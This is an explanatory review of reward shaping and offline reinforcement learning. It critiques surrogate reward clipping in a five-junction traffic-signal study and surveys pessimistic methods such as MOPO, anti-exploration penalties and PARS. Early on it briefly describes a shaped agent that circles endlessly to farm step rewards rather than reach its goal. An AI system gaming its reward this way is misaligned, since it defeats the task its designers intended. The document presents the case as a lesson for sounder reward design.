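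A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies the equilibria of players who give a weight of α to everyone's total cost and 1 − α to their own, much as in the plain mixture. In one case, players choose among resources such as roads, and the cost of each resource rises linearly with the number of users. The total cost at the worst equilibrium can then be up to (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) times the optimum, which is 2.5 times for entirely selfish players and 3 times for players who consider only the total. For the best equilibrium, the paper proves an upper limit of 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

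More weight on the common goal can thus improve the best stable outcome and make the worst one worse. Players who consider how their choices affect many others may refuse a change that a selfish player would make, so more combinations of choices are stable, including bad ones. But in a simpler game where all players have the same options and each picks a single resource, the bound for the worst equilibrium without random choices falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises.

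These results concern players who choose resources and have uncapped rewards, so the numbers do not transfer to traffic lights with SRC. But they rule out a general argument that the one-agent bound must also hold for five controllers.

### Potential-based shaping

SRC is a form of reward shaping, the long-standing practice of adding rewards to make learning easier. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example of how this can go wrong. A cyclist loses 1 per step and receives 100 at a goal, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 on every round trip and earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

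The cure is to take the 3 away again when the cyclist goes back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds to each transition from s to s′ the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer picks.

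The proof, which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives in a few lines, consists in adding up the extra rewards. Over the first two steps they come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels, and the same happens at every later step. In an endless run with a bounded potential, the term for the latest state shrinks to zero, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy.

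For a junction, the potential could be the negative of the number of waiting cars. If a queue falls from 40 cars to 20, the extra reward at γ = 0.9 is −18 + 40 = 22. If the queue returns to 40 in the next cycle, the extra reward is −36 + 20 = −16, or −14.4 after discounting. The total is 7.6, the same as if the queue had stayed at 40 for both cycles.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the extra rewards on a loop can all be positive, although this result is often misunderstood to mean that they must be zero. For example, at γ = 0.9, an agent earns an extra 10 each time it stays in a state with a potential of −100. If it stays forever, the discounted total of these rewards is 100, which is again −Φ(s₀), so a policy that leaves the state gets the same discounted total of extra reward.

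The capped local reward in SRC is not potential-based. Two policies that start from the same traffic can collect clipped local returns of −200 and −250, and this difference can reverse their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that is not potential-based may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Potential-based shaping also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when there are several agents, but SRC does not guarantee this. A designer who wanted to use local waiting times only to speed up learning could put them into a potential and avoid these problems.

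Potential-based shaping can change the policy that a batch agent learns, as a regulariser is supposed to, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with the extra rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them that starts with the potential added to its initial values. If an agent keeps trying all actions, experience eventually replaces those initial values. In a batch, a table entry for an unrecorded action keeps its initial value, so the potential can still affect the learned policy.

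The simplest case is adding a constant b to every reward, which corresponds to a potential of −b/(1 − γ) in every state. If the value table starts at zero, recorded actions that earn −20 per cycle look worse than untried ones. If the designer adds 30 to every reward, the recorded actions earn 10 per cycle, and at γ = 0.9 their value rises to 100. The untried actions stay at 0 and now look worse than the recorded ones.

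Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, apply this idea to neural networks, whose outputs usually start near zero. They argue that shifting rewards up makes an agent cautious about unseen actions and shifting them down makes it curious about them, and they report that an upward shift improved existing offline methods. The argument is weaker for a network than for a table, because training a network on recorded actions also changes its estimates for unrecorded ones.

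Clipping on its own does not make an agent cautious, because it can only lower recorded rewards. In the example with eight recorded cycles, a cap of −20 lowers the average local reward from −27.9 to −29. If the estimate for an untried action stays near zero, the recorded actions look slightly worse by comparison than they did under the plain mixture. Neither the shift nor the cap depends on how much data the batch contains for an action, whereas other methods subtract a penalty that grows as the data become scarce.

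## What the traffic-signal experiment shows

Wu and colleagues tested surrogate reward clipping only once, on a network of five junctions in a congested metropolitan area, simulated in VISSIM. The junctions have 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 phases, so a timetable consists of 14 durations. The simulation covered the half hour from 17:30, when congestion was worst. Clipping was one part of a two-stage system that first searched for a better fixed timetable and then trained controllers to adjust that timetable to the traffic.

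### A better timetable first

The first stage started from the city's current timetable and improved it using evolution strategies, a random search method. In each round, the search drew ten random changes to the phase durations, tried each change and its opposite in the simulator, and shifted the timetable towards the changes that gave shorter waits. All five junctions had to keep the same cycle length, which left ten durations free to vary, and no phase could last less than ten seconds. Thirty rounds, or 600 simulator queries, cut the average waiting time by about 25 per cent.

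The current timetable seems to have been easy to improve. The search found early on that the timetable's cycle was too long, and that waits fell when two busy phases at the first junction got a larger share of the cycle. The search was not batch learning, because it tried every candidate in the simulator.

### Learning from the timetable's record

Wu and colleagues used VISSIM again for the second stage. They recorded transitions under a fixed plan and trained MADDPG on them without further trials. They added two components besides clipping.

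Bounded action lets each controller adjust a phase's timetabled duration by at most δ seconds in either direction. If the timetable gives a phase 40 seconds and δ is 5, the controller can choose anything from 35 to 45. Wu and colleagues introduced this limit because controllers that learned whole durations from scratch easily ended up much worse than the plan that had produced the data. Green lights at neighbouring junctions have to be coordinated, and a controller that cannot communicate during operation can easily disrupt this. The limit also keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so it may reduce extrapolation error by itself.

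Batch augmentation gets more transitions out of each recorded cycle. Suppose a junction has two phases of 50 seconds, and sensors record the traffic every 10 seconds. Ten seconds into the first phase, 40 seconds of it remain, followed by 50 seconds of the second. The data from that recorded state onwards is therefore a real example of a cycle with a 40-second first phase. Later recordings give examples with first phases of 30, 20 and 10 seconds, so one transition becomes five. The same cycle can't provide examples with a longer first phase or a different second phase length.

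For junctions with more phases, augmentation also includes the network that predicts the average reward within each phase. This network gets a training example at every sampling step, and its predictions are less noisy than the measured total for one cycle. The critic's target then weights each prediction by its phase's timetabled duration and ignores the controller's adjustment. If a phase lasts 45 seconds but is timetabled for 40, its weight is about 11 per cent too low. Wu and colleagues accept some of this bias in exchange for lower variance, and a small δ limits the bias.

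Besides reducing noise, augmentation may have provided the only data on nonzero adjustments. Wu and colleagues describe the batch as sampled with the fixed plan and mention no random changes to it. If there were none, every original transition has an adjustment of zero, so the original batch contains no evidence about whether any other adjustment would be better. The augmented transitions provide some, but only for shorter first phases.

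### The ablation

In an ablation study, which compares a system with versions that lack some of its parts, Wu and colleagues plotted waiting time during training for plain MADDPG and five other versions. Plain MADDPG never beat the timetable it started from. Versions with augmentation reached lower waiting times than their counterparts without it, but their waiting times soon began to rise again unless they also had clipping. The two versions with clipping, one with augmentation and one without, stayed stable. With all three components, the controllers cut waiting time by 15 per cent compared with the improved timetable.

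Elsewhere the paper gives this figure as 16 per cent, and it gives the total improvement over the city's current timetable as both 35 and 36 per cent. Rounding may explain the differences. Cutting a 100-second wait by 25 per cent leaves 75 seconds, and cutting that by 15 per cent leaves 63.75, a total reduction of about 36 per cent. About 25 of those 36 points come from the search in the simulator, so the total improvement is a poor measure of what batch learning contributed.

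The stable curves are evidence that something in the clipped versions helped, but they don't show that it was the cap. Six curves cannot cover all eight combinations of the three components. More importantly, Wu and colleagues report no run with the plain mixture of global and local rewards. Clipping adds a local reward and then caps it, so a version with an uncapped local reward might have been just as stable. The cap was meant to remove the need to tune the weight α, but the paper does not give the value of α, let alone results for several values. It also does not report the batch size, the value of δ or which quartile was used for the cap.

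The paper doesn't compare clipping with early stopping. The versions without clipping improved at first, and the paper doesn't report whether their best waiting times were worse than the final results with clipping. If one of them reached the shortest waiting time overall, clipping made training safer but didn't produce a better controller. That stability would still be valuable, because a city without a simulator could not have found the best moment to stop.

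The text does not state how many training runs each curve is based on, or give a range for the 15 per cent figure. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot with the random starting weights, and a curve that turns upwards in one run might not in another. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds, with ten test episodes for each final policy. A reader could use the same information about the traffic controllers to judge whether the difference between the clipped and unclipped versions was larger than chance would produce.

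Wu and colleagues took the idea of extrapolation error from Fujimoto and colleagues but report no comparison with BCQ, the batch method from the same paper. Their only outside baseline in the second stage is MADDPG, which was not designed for fixed batches, so beating it is weak evidence for their method.

The abstract describes learning "from batch data without a simulator", which is true of the training updates in the second stage. But the simulator produced the starting timetable, the batch and the test results. The count of 600 queries covers only the search for the timetable. Data from real streets would reflect problems absent from VISSIM's data, such as broken sensors and roadworks, and the controllers would then have to handle real traffic. *From Observation to Intervention*, the study of bus holding, kept its simulator more separate from learning by using it only to assess policies.

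### Credit assignment as a rival explanation

Clipping may have helped because the local reward reflects the effect of each controller's own actions more clearly than the network's average waiting time does. This would ease the credit-assignment problem (working out each agent's share in a common result), which has little to do with overfitting.

The difficulty grows with the number of agents. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved that an algorithm relying only on a global reward needs, in the worst case, a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents, n. They also describe algorithms that use local rewards and need on the order of log n examples. Ignoring constant factors, going from 5 junctions to 500 multiplies the first requirement by 100 and the second by only about 4. For a batch of fixed size, adding a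 local reward can therefore have much the same effect as adding data.

Local rewards also help agents that have no fixed batch to overfit, such as those in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* and Mao and colleagues' routers. Better credit assignment most obviously explains faster learning, whereas Wu and colleagues say that clipping kept waiting times from rising later. But better credit assignment and reduced overfitting overlap as explanations, because a less noisy reward leaves less noise to overfit.

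An experiment with a single junction could help to separate the two explanations, credit assignment and overfitting. There the local and global rewards are the same, so a local term adds no information about which controller caused what. If clipping still prevented the decline, credit assignment could not be the reason. Training the five controllers on fresh data from the simulator would also help. If the local reward then helped as much as it does on a fixed batch, overfitting to the batch would be an unlikely explanation for its benefit.

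### Later work on batches with several agents

*CODA* (2026) describes a difficulty in offline learning with several agents that neither a local reward nor a cap addresses. The agents may settle on incompatible behaviour even though each one acts optimally according to the batch. The two junctions described earlier, for example, do well only if they choose the same timing. If the batch contains cycles in which both lights were early and cycles in which both were late, one controller may settle on early and the other on late. Agents that learn online, by contrast, keep adapting to each other's changes. *CODA* tries to recover some of this adaptation by generating artificial trajectories that follow the agents' current policies.

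Even small departures from the recorded actions can be harmful here. Suppose each of five controllers picks an adjustment that appears in a tenth of the recorded cycles. If the recorded adjustments were independent of each other, all five would occur together in only one cycle in 100,000. Bounded action keeps each adjustment small but doesn't ensure that the combination is common in the record. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that slight deviations that would do little harm with one agent could severely damage coordination.

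Their study used 16,384 training runs, with eight seeds per configuration. They varied how the agents' values combine into a joint value, how the critic learns and how the policy follows from the critic. The critic's learning rule mattered least. Policies that imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones, were more reliable than policies that maximise the critic's estimate with a penalty for leaving the data. MADDPG's actors also maximise the critic's estimate, and only the bounds on their actions keep them near the data.

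Lee and colleagues also tested value decomposition, another way to assign credit. Each agent has its own value function, and a further function combines these into one value that training fits to the team's reward. The agents thus learn their separate contributions without receiving separate rewards. Using a neural network as the combining function gave the best or second-best result in 17 of 24 comparisons, but only after a correction. Without it, the combined values grew exponentially, even on expert data. They attribute this to a condition like the one in the earlier one-state example, where estimates grow without limit if the discount factor times the network's response exceeds 1. The correction rescales the training errors by the spread of the values, which leaves the correct solution unchanged. In their test tasks, every agent treats the team's reward as its own, so the study can't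 show whether real local rewards would have done better.

*B3C* (2025) caps the critic's target rather than the reward. The cap is the highest return of any recorded episode, multiplied by an adjustable constant. This directly stops a runaway estimate, whereas surrogate reward clipping still lets the target rise through bootstrapping. The cap would need some adaptation for traffic signals, because waiting-time rewards are all negative. The return for the last few cycles of a rush hour is therefore correctly higher than the return for any complete rush hour, and the cap would push it down.

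### Offline signal control since 2020

No one appears to have published another test of surrogate reward clipping, and later work on offline signal control has largely developed without it. Two years after Wu and colleagues' paper, Kunjir and Chawla (2022) wrote in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied offline reinforcement learning to the problem before.

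Several later systems learn signal control from recorded data. *OffLight* (2024) learns from records that mix several behaviour policies, with reported travel times up to 7.8 per cent lower and queues up to 11.2 per cent shorter than with earlier offline methods. Su, Sun and Deng (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decision Transformer for Multi-Agent Traffic Coordination*, use no value functions. Their model learns to predict the recorded action from the traffic and the return that followed, and in operation the designer sets the return input to a high value. Travel times were 5 to 6 per cent lower than with the strongest baseline. All the junctions shared one reward based on waiting time across the road network, with no local term, but the model also received information about neighbouring junctions. Removing that part of the design reduced performance by 8.4 per cent. These percentages are not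 comparable with Wu and colleagues' 15 per cent, which measures waiting time against a fixed timetable.

*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) compared the same kind of action prediction with IQL, a value-based batch method, on the related task of giving priority to emergency vehicles. Emergency vehicles took 88.6 seconds with action prediction, 10.9 per cent less than with IQL. A version for several agents was slower on a four-by-four grid, at 92.4 seconds, so coordination between junctions doesn't necessarily shorten journeys.

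Real traffic records are harder to work with than simulated ones. *Data Might be Enough* (2023) says that suitable data sets are difficult to obtain, and that a fixed cycle of phases, the arrangement that Wu and colleagues assumed, is preferred at most real junctions. *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* (2023) did use historical data from a real junction. The data were too coarse to contain rewards, so the researchers inferred them with a model based on traffic-flow theory. They still evaluated their approach in a simulator, which they had fitted closely to the real data.

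Kunjir and Chawla's experiment gives the best indication of how well standard batch methods learn from data recorded under a fixed timetable. They simulated a roundabout with eleven phases and 68 vehicle detectors, and recorded a day or a week of traffic under a plan that cycled through all the phases regardless of traffic. They trained each method with five seeds. None of BCQ, TD3+BC and two methods that learn a model of the environment beat the plan, even with their best settings. It is therefore far from certain that BCQ would have outperformed clipping in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

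BCQ failed because it excludes actions that the behaviour policy rarely took, and this plan used every phase equally often, so there was nothing to exclude. The data were more varied than one might expect from a timetable, because the controller chose a phase every ten seconds and the record covered each phase under many traffic conditions. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, the same timetable would count as one action repeated every cycle. The definition of an action can therefore determine how useful a timetable's record is for learning.

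A small example shows how an agent can use such variety. Two roads cross, one with three times as much traffic as the other. The recorded plan alternates the green light between them and moves an average of three vehicles per step. In one recorded state, the quiet road had the green light with two vehicles on it, while the busy road had five. Kunjir and Chawla's method, A-DAC, learned from similar states to give the busy road the green light instead, and its policy moved four vehicles per step, the maximum possible.

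At the roundabout, A-DAC clearly improved on the timetable, and with a week of data it matched an agent trained online. With data recorded from a partly trained controller, TD3+BC gave the largest improvement, but A-DAC again beat the recorded policy. A-DAC averages the rewards of the most similar recorded cases and subtracts a penalty that grows with their distance from the current one. It calculates the size of the penalty from the rewards in the batch, so it needed no test runs to set it, whereas an earlier version with a fixed penalty needed six.

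## Reward penalties that grow where data are scarce

A-DAC's penalty is an example of pessimism, which means giving an action a low but plausible value where data about it are scarce. A pessimistic penalty depends on how much data the record contains, unlike the cap in surrogate reward clipping.

In the example of the eleven slot machines, with 1,000 recorded plays of arm A and one of each poorer arm, an agent that picks the highest average almost always picks a poorer arm that happened to pay 1. If the agent first subtracts 1/√n from each arm's average, where n is the number of recorded plays of that arm, arm A drops from 0.6 to 0.57. A poorer arm that paid 1 drops to 0, and one that paid nothing drops to −1, so the agent picks A.

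The penalty must be slightly larger, about 1.64/√n, to give 95 per cent confidence that none of the eleven penalised averages is above its arm's true mean. Arm A's penalised average then drops to 0.55 and those of the lucky arms to −0.64, so the agent's choice stays the same.

### What pessimism guarantees

Call the penalised estimate of an action its lower bound, and suppose that no lower bound is above the true value. The agent chooses the action with the highest lower bound. That action's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best action. Therefore

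loss ≤ true value of the best action − lower bound of the best action

Jiang and Xie point out that the loss depends only on how far the agent underestimates the best action. With a penalty of 1/√n, that underestimate is about 0.03 for arm A, and it would stay the same with a thousand poor arms instead of ten. The corresponding guarantee for an agent that picks the highest plain average depends on the largest error among all the arms.

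The same argument works with any other action in place of the best one. Suppose one of the ten arms has a true mean reward of 0.9. The agent won't choose that arm, because a single play can't raise the arm's lower bound above 0, but it will still do about as well as if it played arm A.

With a series of decisions, whole policies take the place of arms. The guarantee then depends on the coverage coefficient C, which was about 100 for a policy that always used an extended green recorded in one cycle in a hundred. For one pessimistic method, Jiang and Xie give the bound

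J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ V/(1 − γ) × √(C log(K/δ) / n)

where J is the real return, π̂ the learned policy, π any policy to compare it with, and C the coefficient of π. V is the largest possible return, n the number of recorded transitions, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. K is the number of candidate value functions times the number of candidate policies, and the sign ≲ leaves out a constant factor. Matching a policy with C = 100 to a given accuracy takes 100 times as many transitions as matching one with C = 1.

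The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. Without pessimism, the bound contains the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, so the data have to cover all of them. That can be impossible with a record of any realistic size. If a controller chooses between two durations in each of ten cycles, and every sequence of choices leads to a different traffic state, there are 1,024 sequences. At least one of them makes up at most 1/1,024 of the record, so the largest coefficient is at least 1,024 however the city collects its data. But if one good sequence makes up a tenth of the record, its coefficient is 10.

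In each round, PEVI, a method by Jin and colleagues that Jiang and Xie analyse, fits a function to the usual targets and then subtracts an uncertainty term b(s,a) from the fitted value of every state-action pair. The next round's targets use the lowered values, so penalties spread backwards just as rewards do. Lowering a pair's value by b has the same effect as lowering its reward by b, so PEVI in effect learns from the rewards r − b. If b is always at least as large as the error of the fit, the loss against a comparison policy is at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties along that policy's path, regardless of the penalties on other policies. For a comparison policy with a penalty of 1 at every step, the bound is 20 at γ = 0.9.

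Calculating b is the hard part. When the value function is a weighted sum of known features, a formula from ordinary regression gives a large b to state-action pairs whose combinations of features are rare in the record. If every pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to a constant divided by √(n + 1), which is close to the penalty on the slot machines. Neural networks have no such formula. Jiang and Xie describe a common substitute that applies the linear formula to the signals in a network's last layer, but the proof no longer holds for it.

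### MOPO

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, put the penalty on the rewards in a learned world model. They first fit an ensemble, which is a group of neural networks trained independently on the same task. Given a state and an action, each network predicts an average next state and reward, and also how widely the outcome may vary around them. Training then starts short simulated runs from recorded states, with the current policy choosing the actions. Each simulated step gets the reward

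r − λ u(s,a)

where r is the predicted reward, u(s,a) the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts, and λ (lambda) the weight of the penalty. The policy trains on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, then produces new simulated runs, and so on. The networks themselves stay fixed, because no new data arrive.

The method comes with a theorem for an ideal version of u. Write Ĵ(π) for a policy's return in the model without the penalty, and U(π) for the discounted sum of u along its simulated runs. Yu and colleagues show that Ĵ(π) differs from the real return J(π) by at most λU(π) if u is never smaller than the model's error and λ is large enough. The penalised return Ĵ(π) − λU(π) is then at most J(π) and at least J(π) − 2λU(π). Since the learned policy π̂ has the highest penalised return,

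J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

for every policy π. If π is the behaviour policy, the model should be accurate along its path and U(π) small, so the learned policy should do about as well as the recorded behaviour or better. If π is the best possible policy, the loss depends on the model's errors along that policy's path and nowhere else. When the model also has to learn the reward, u must cover errors in the predicted reward too.

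The λ that the theorem requires can be very large. If we assume only that rewards in the environment are no larger than 60 in size, λ is 0.9 × 60/(1 − 0.9) = 540 at γ = 0.9. If u is only 0.01 in every cycle, U is 0.1 and the theorem's bound on the loss is 108, more than half the size of the −200 return in the traffic examples. Yu and colleagues instead let the user choose λ, which brings back the problem of choosing it without trials.

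Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a public collection of recorded data for comparing batch methods. The 12 data sets came from three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) and four kinds of behaviour policy. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Averaged over six seeds, MOPO scored highest on 6 of the 12 data sets. It did best on the varied records of agents that were still learning, scoring 67.5 on Hopper, where plain imitation scored 11.8. On data from a single half-trained policy, it was never the best, and on Walker2d it scored 17.8 against 81.3 for a method that keeps the policy close to the data. Yu and colleagues suspect that such data contain too few different actions for the model to generalise well. They also describe MOPO as strongest on most of the data sets that mix expert and weaker behaviour, but it scored highest on only one of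 the three.

Comparing MOPO with MBPO, the unpenalised method it extends, is more informative about the penalty. MOPO scored higher in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was Hopper with partly expert data, where MBPO scored 56.0 and MOPO 23.7, while plain imitation scored 111.9. Scores often varied widely between seeds. On partly expert HalfCheetah data, for example, MOPO averaged 63.3 with a standard deviation of 38.0.

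Two further tasks required the agent to leave the recorded behaviour. The HalfCheetah data showed running, but a new reward also favoured jumping. The best recorded episode would have scored 1,809 under this reward. MOPO's policies scored 4,017 on average, MBPO's 2,971, and those of the best model-free method 1,070. In the second task, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, modestly more than the best recorded episode (2,312) and a model-free method (2,333). The penalty was essential in this task, since MBPO, which lacks it, scored only 14.

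MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, ends a simulated run when the uncertainty at a step exceeds a threshold. In a task where every reward is negative, as in the traffic example, ending the run must carry a large negative reward, or the agent will try to end it early. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of allowing a few risky steps on the way to familiar states. Suppose one uncertain cycle incurs a penalty of 50 but raises the reward by 10 in every later cycle. At γ = 0.9 the later gain is worth 90, so an agent trained with MOPO would take the risk, while a threshold below that level of uncertainty would end the run before the gain.

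### Penalising novelty without a model

Researchers in online learning often do the opposite of pessimism and encourage an agent to explore by adding a reward bonus that is high for unfamiliar state-action pairs. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) turn this bonus into a penalty for batch learning. They first observe that the obvious way to do this has almost no effect.

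The obvious way is to subtract the bonus b(s,a) from each recorded reward, so that the target becomes

r − b(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′)

But (s,a) comes from the record, so it isn't novel and its bonus is close to zero. The maximum can still come from an untried action a′ with an inflated value. In the earlier example, every duration had a correct value of −200 and the network gave −100 to an untried one, which made the target −110. Subtracting a bonus close to zero leaves the target at about −110.

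Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract the bonus from the bootstrapped value:

r + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − b(s′,a′))

If the bonus for the untried duration is 150, its penalised value is −250, so the maximum is instead −200, the value of a recorded duration. The target is then −20 + 0.9 × (−200) = −200, which is correct. The policy must also choose actions using the penalised values.

The two forms are equivalent in an exact calculation that updates every state-action pair. Let Q be the values learned from the rewards r − b, and let Q′ = Q + b. Adding b to both sides of the update for Q gives the update for Q′, with b now subtracted inside the maximum. The actions that maximise Q also maximise Q′ − b, so both calculations produce the same policies. This equivalence depends on updating the unrecorded pairs, because those pairs have the lower rewards, but a batch contains no transitions for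 them. MOPO can put its penalty on the reward because its simulated runs supply transitions for unrecorded actions.

The argument assumes that the bonus is near zero for every recorded pair, but a count-based penalty can be large for a pair with few records. If a slot machine has only one recorded payout, the penalty subtracts a full point from it, which is enough to correct the choice of arm. Subtracting such a penalty from recorded rewards can therefore protect against errors from small samples, but it offers no direct protection against extrapolation to pairs missing from the data.

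To measure novelty, Rezaeifar and colleagues trained a network to compress each recorded state and action into 12 numbers and reconstruct the action from them. The reconstruction is poor for unfamiliar actions, and its squared error is the bonus. They combined this with TD3 and tested it on D4RL with ten seeds. On locomotion tasks, the method averaged 50.3, against 52.3 for CQL, which lowers value estimates directly. On tasks with a simulated hand, it averaged 42.6, against 40.3 for CQL. It scored close to 0 on six of the twelve hand data sets, so the other six account for nearly all of that average. They chose the penalty weights from 25 combinations using results on these same tasks, but used one combination for all locomotion tasks and one for all hand tasks.

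They also tried random network distillation, a popular exploration bonus that trains one network on the recorded pairs to predict the outputs of another with fixed random weights. A large prediction error should indicate an unfamiliar pair. In their tests, the error was about as large for recorded actions as for random ones, and they concluded that the method could not distinguish them well enough.

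Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) and got the opposite result. The prediction error separated recorded from altered actions about as well as the disagreement among 25 value networks did. They found that the second network in the earlier study's published code had two fewer layers than the first, so it may have been too small to learn the first network's outputs even for recorded pairs. They could not confirm that this was the cause, because the earlier paper did not list its final settings.

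But their own first version also performed badly. To find out why, they removed the critic and trained the policy only to make the bonus small. The policy should have learned to copy the recorded actions, which have the lowest bonus. With most designs of the random network, however, the bonus stayed high, and the policy could even move further from the recorded actions. The design that worked uses the state to rescale and shift the signals that the network computes from the action. A good measure of novelty must therefore both recognise unfamiliar actions and change smoothly enough for training to lead the policy back to familiar ones.

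Results were still sensitive to the design. Nikulin and colleagues kept that random network and compared four ways of feeding the state and action into the second network. The average score over six locomotion data sets ranged from 67.3 to 99.9. A designer with only a batch would not have had these scores to choose the best of the four.

### Scaling rewards and penalising impossible actions

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* presents PARS, a method meant to make the value function decrease beyond the recorded actions without measuring novelty. PARS first multiplies every reward by a large constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but can change how a network extrapolates.

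A network's outputs start near zero. If the targets are positive, training raises the outputs for recorded actions and for any other actions that the network treats as similar. The aim is to make the network treat distant actions as less similar, so that their values stay low. A larger reward scale helps because fitting larger targets to the same accuracy requires finer distinctions. For example, five equal steps can approximate the line y = x between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.2. For y = 5x, five steps give an error of up to 1, and reducing it to 0.2 takes 25 steps.

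Reward scaling works only in combination with layer normalisation. An ordinary network can avoid the extra detail by stretching or shrinking its internal signals, and layer normalisation prevents this by keeping their size fixed. In a small regression test, the predicted values outside the recorded region rose steeply without layer normalisation and less steeply with it. They fell noticeably when layer normalisation was combined with a reward scale 100 times larger. The true values also rise outside the recorded region, so the lower predictions are conservative rather than more accurate.

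The reasoning depends on the targets being positive. A traffic controller's rewards are all negative, so the designer would first have to shift them upwards, as Sun and colleagues propose.

The second part of PARS adds a penalty for actions that the agent could never perform. If the allowed range is −1 to 1, training samples actions 100 or 1,000 times beyond it and pulls their values towards the lowest possible return. For a junction with a worst reward of −60 and γ = 0.9, that would be −600 at the original reward scale. This is meant to make the value function slope downwards past the edge of the data. The impossible actions have to be far from the allowed range, because sampling them close to it distorted the values of real actions and lowered the scores. The penalty applies to the value estimates and leaves the recorded rewards unchanged. It also doesn't depend on how much data an action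 has. An untried green light of 35 seconds, between recorded ones of 30 and 40 seconds, gets no direct penalty, and its value still depends on how the network interpolates between them.

PARS extends TD3+BC, a method that also rewards the policy for staying close to the recorded actions. The study compared it with ten or so earlier methods on 28 D4RL data sets, with five seeds each:

| Tasks | PARS average | Best average among these methods |
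|---|---|---|
| Mazes for a four-legged robot | 81.6 | 60.6 |
| Simulated hand | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| Locomotion | 77.3 | 76.3 |

The gain comes mainly from the mazes. On the two data sets for the largest maze, PARS scored 66.4 and 51.4, while none of these methods exceeded 22.4 on the first or 14.2 on the second. In a separate comparison, some methods designed specifically for reaching goals came much closer. The best of them averaged 75.3 over all the mazes, and another scored 56.6 and 54.6 on the largest, beating PARS on the second data set. The tuning covered about ten sets of hyperparameters, although a single set also did well in the mazes.

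A further test with IQL suggests that reward scaling does more than discourage untried actions. IQL's targets use only recorded actions, so an untried action can't inflate them. Scaling the rewards still raised its score in three mazes, from 66.5 to 83.0, from 45.4 to 60.4 and from 13.3 to 36.6. Adding the penalty on impossible actions made little difference. The study's explanation for the gains from scaling is that a more finely detailed network also estimates the values of recorded actions better.

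### Admitting only rewards that the data can test

The methods so far take the reward as given and lower the value of poorly covered actions. A designer who is still choosing the reward can instead search for a set of admissible reward functions, as Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez do in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*. An admissible reward must lead to policies whose performance is not too far from that of past behaviour, and the recorded runs must be sufficient to evaluate those policies with high confidence.

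A city might be unsure how heavily to weight bus delays against car delays, for example. If a moderate weight on buses favours green-light durations that appear often in the record, the city can reliably estimate the resulting policy's return. An extreme weight might favour a duration the junction has never used, and the method would then reject the weight itself. Prasad and colleagues applied the approach to taking hospital patients off mechanical ventilation, where a reward has to combine several clinical goals.

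An admissible reward may not be the right one, because the recorded data can be excellent for evaluating policies under a reward nobody wants and can rule out the reward that best expresses the clinicians' aims. The approach makes most sense when several rewards seem equally defensible. In surrogate reward clipping, the weight α and the cap also define a family of rewards, which a designer could narrow down using the same two conditions.

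### A penalty that is wrong or too large

Plan Z, the unrecorded plan that clipping failed to reject, had an estimated reward of −15 but a true reward of −40. Plan X had an estimated reward of −25, so a penalty on Z would have to exceed 10 to make the controller choose X. Nothing in the batch shows that a penalty of 5 is too small. The networks in an ensemble are trained on the same data, and they can all predict the wrong reward for Z with high confidence.

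Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their u has no theoretical guarantee. It also mixes two kinds of uncertainty, since the predicted spread includes both randomness in the traffic and ignorance about it. So a plan the city has used thousands of times at an erratic junction can keep a large penalty, even if its average waiting time is known almost exactly. A penalty based on counts would shrink with that much data.

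A correct penalty can also lead the agent to choose a worse arm. Suppose one of the slot machines has been played 25 times with an average payout of 0.75. Subtracting 1/√25 gives 0.55, slightly below arm A's penalised value of 0.57, so the agent chooses A. If the other arm's true mean is 0.75, the agent loses 0.15 per play. The evidence for that arm was reasonably good, since its average is about 1.7 standard errors above 0.6.

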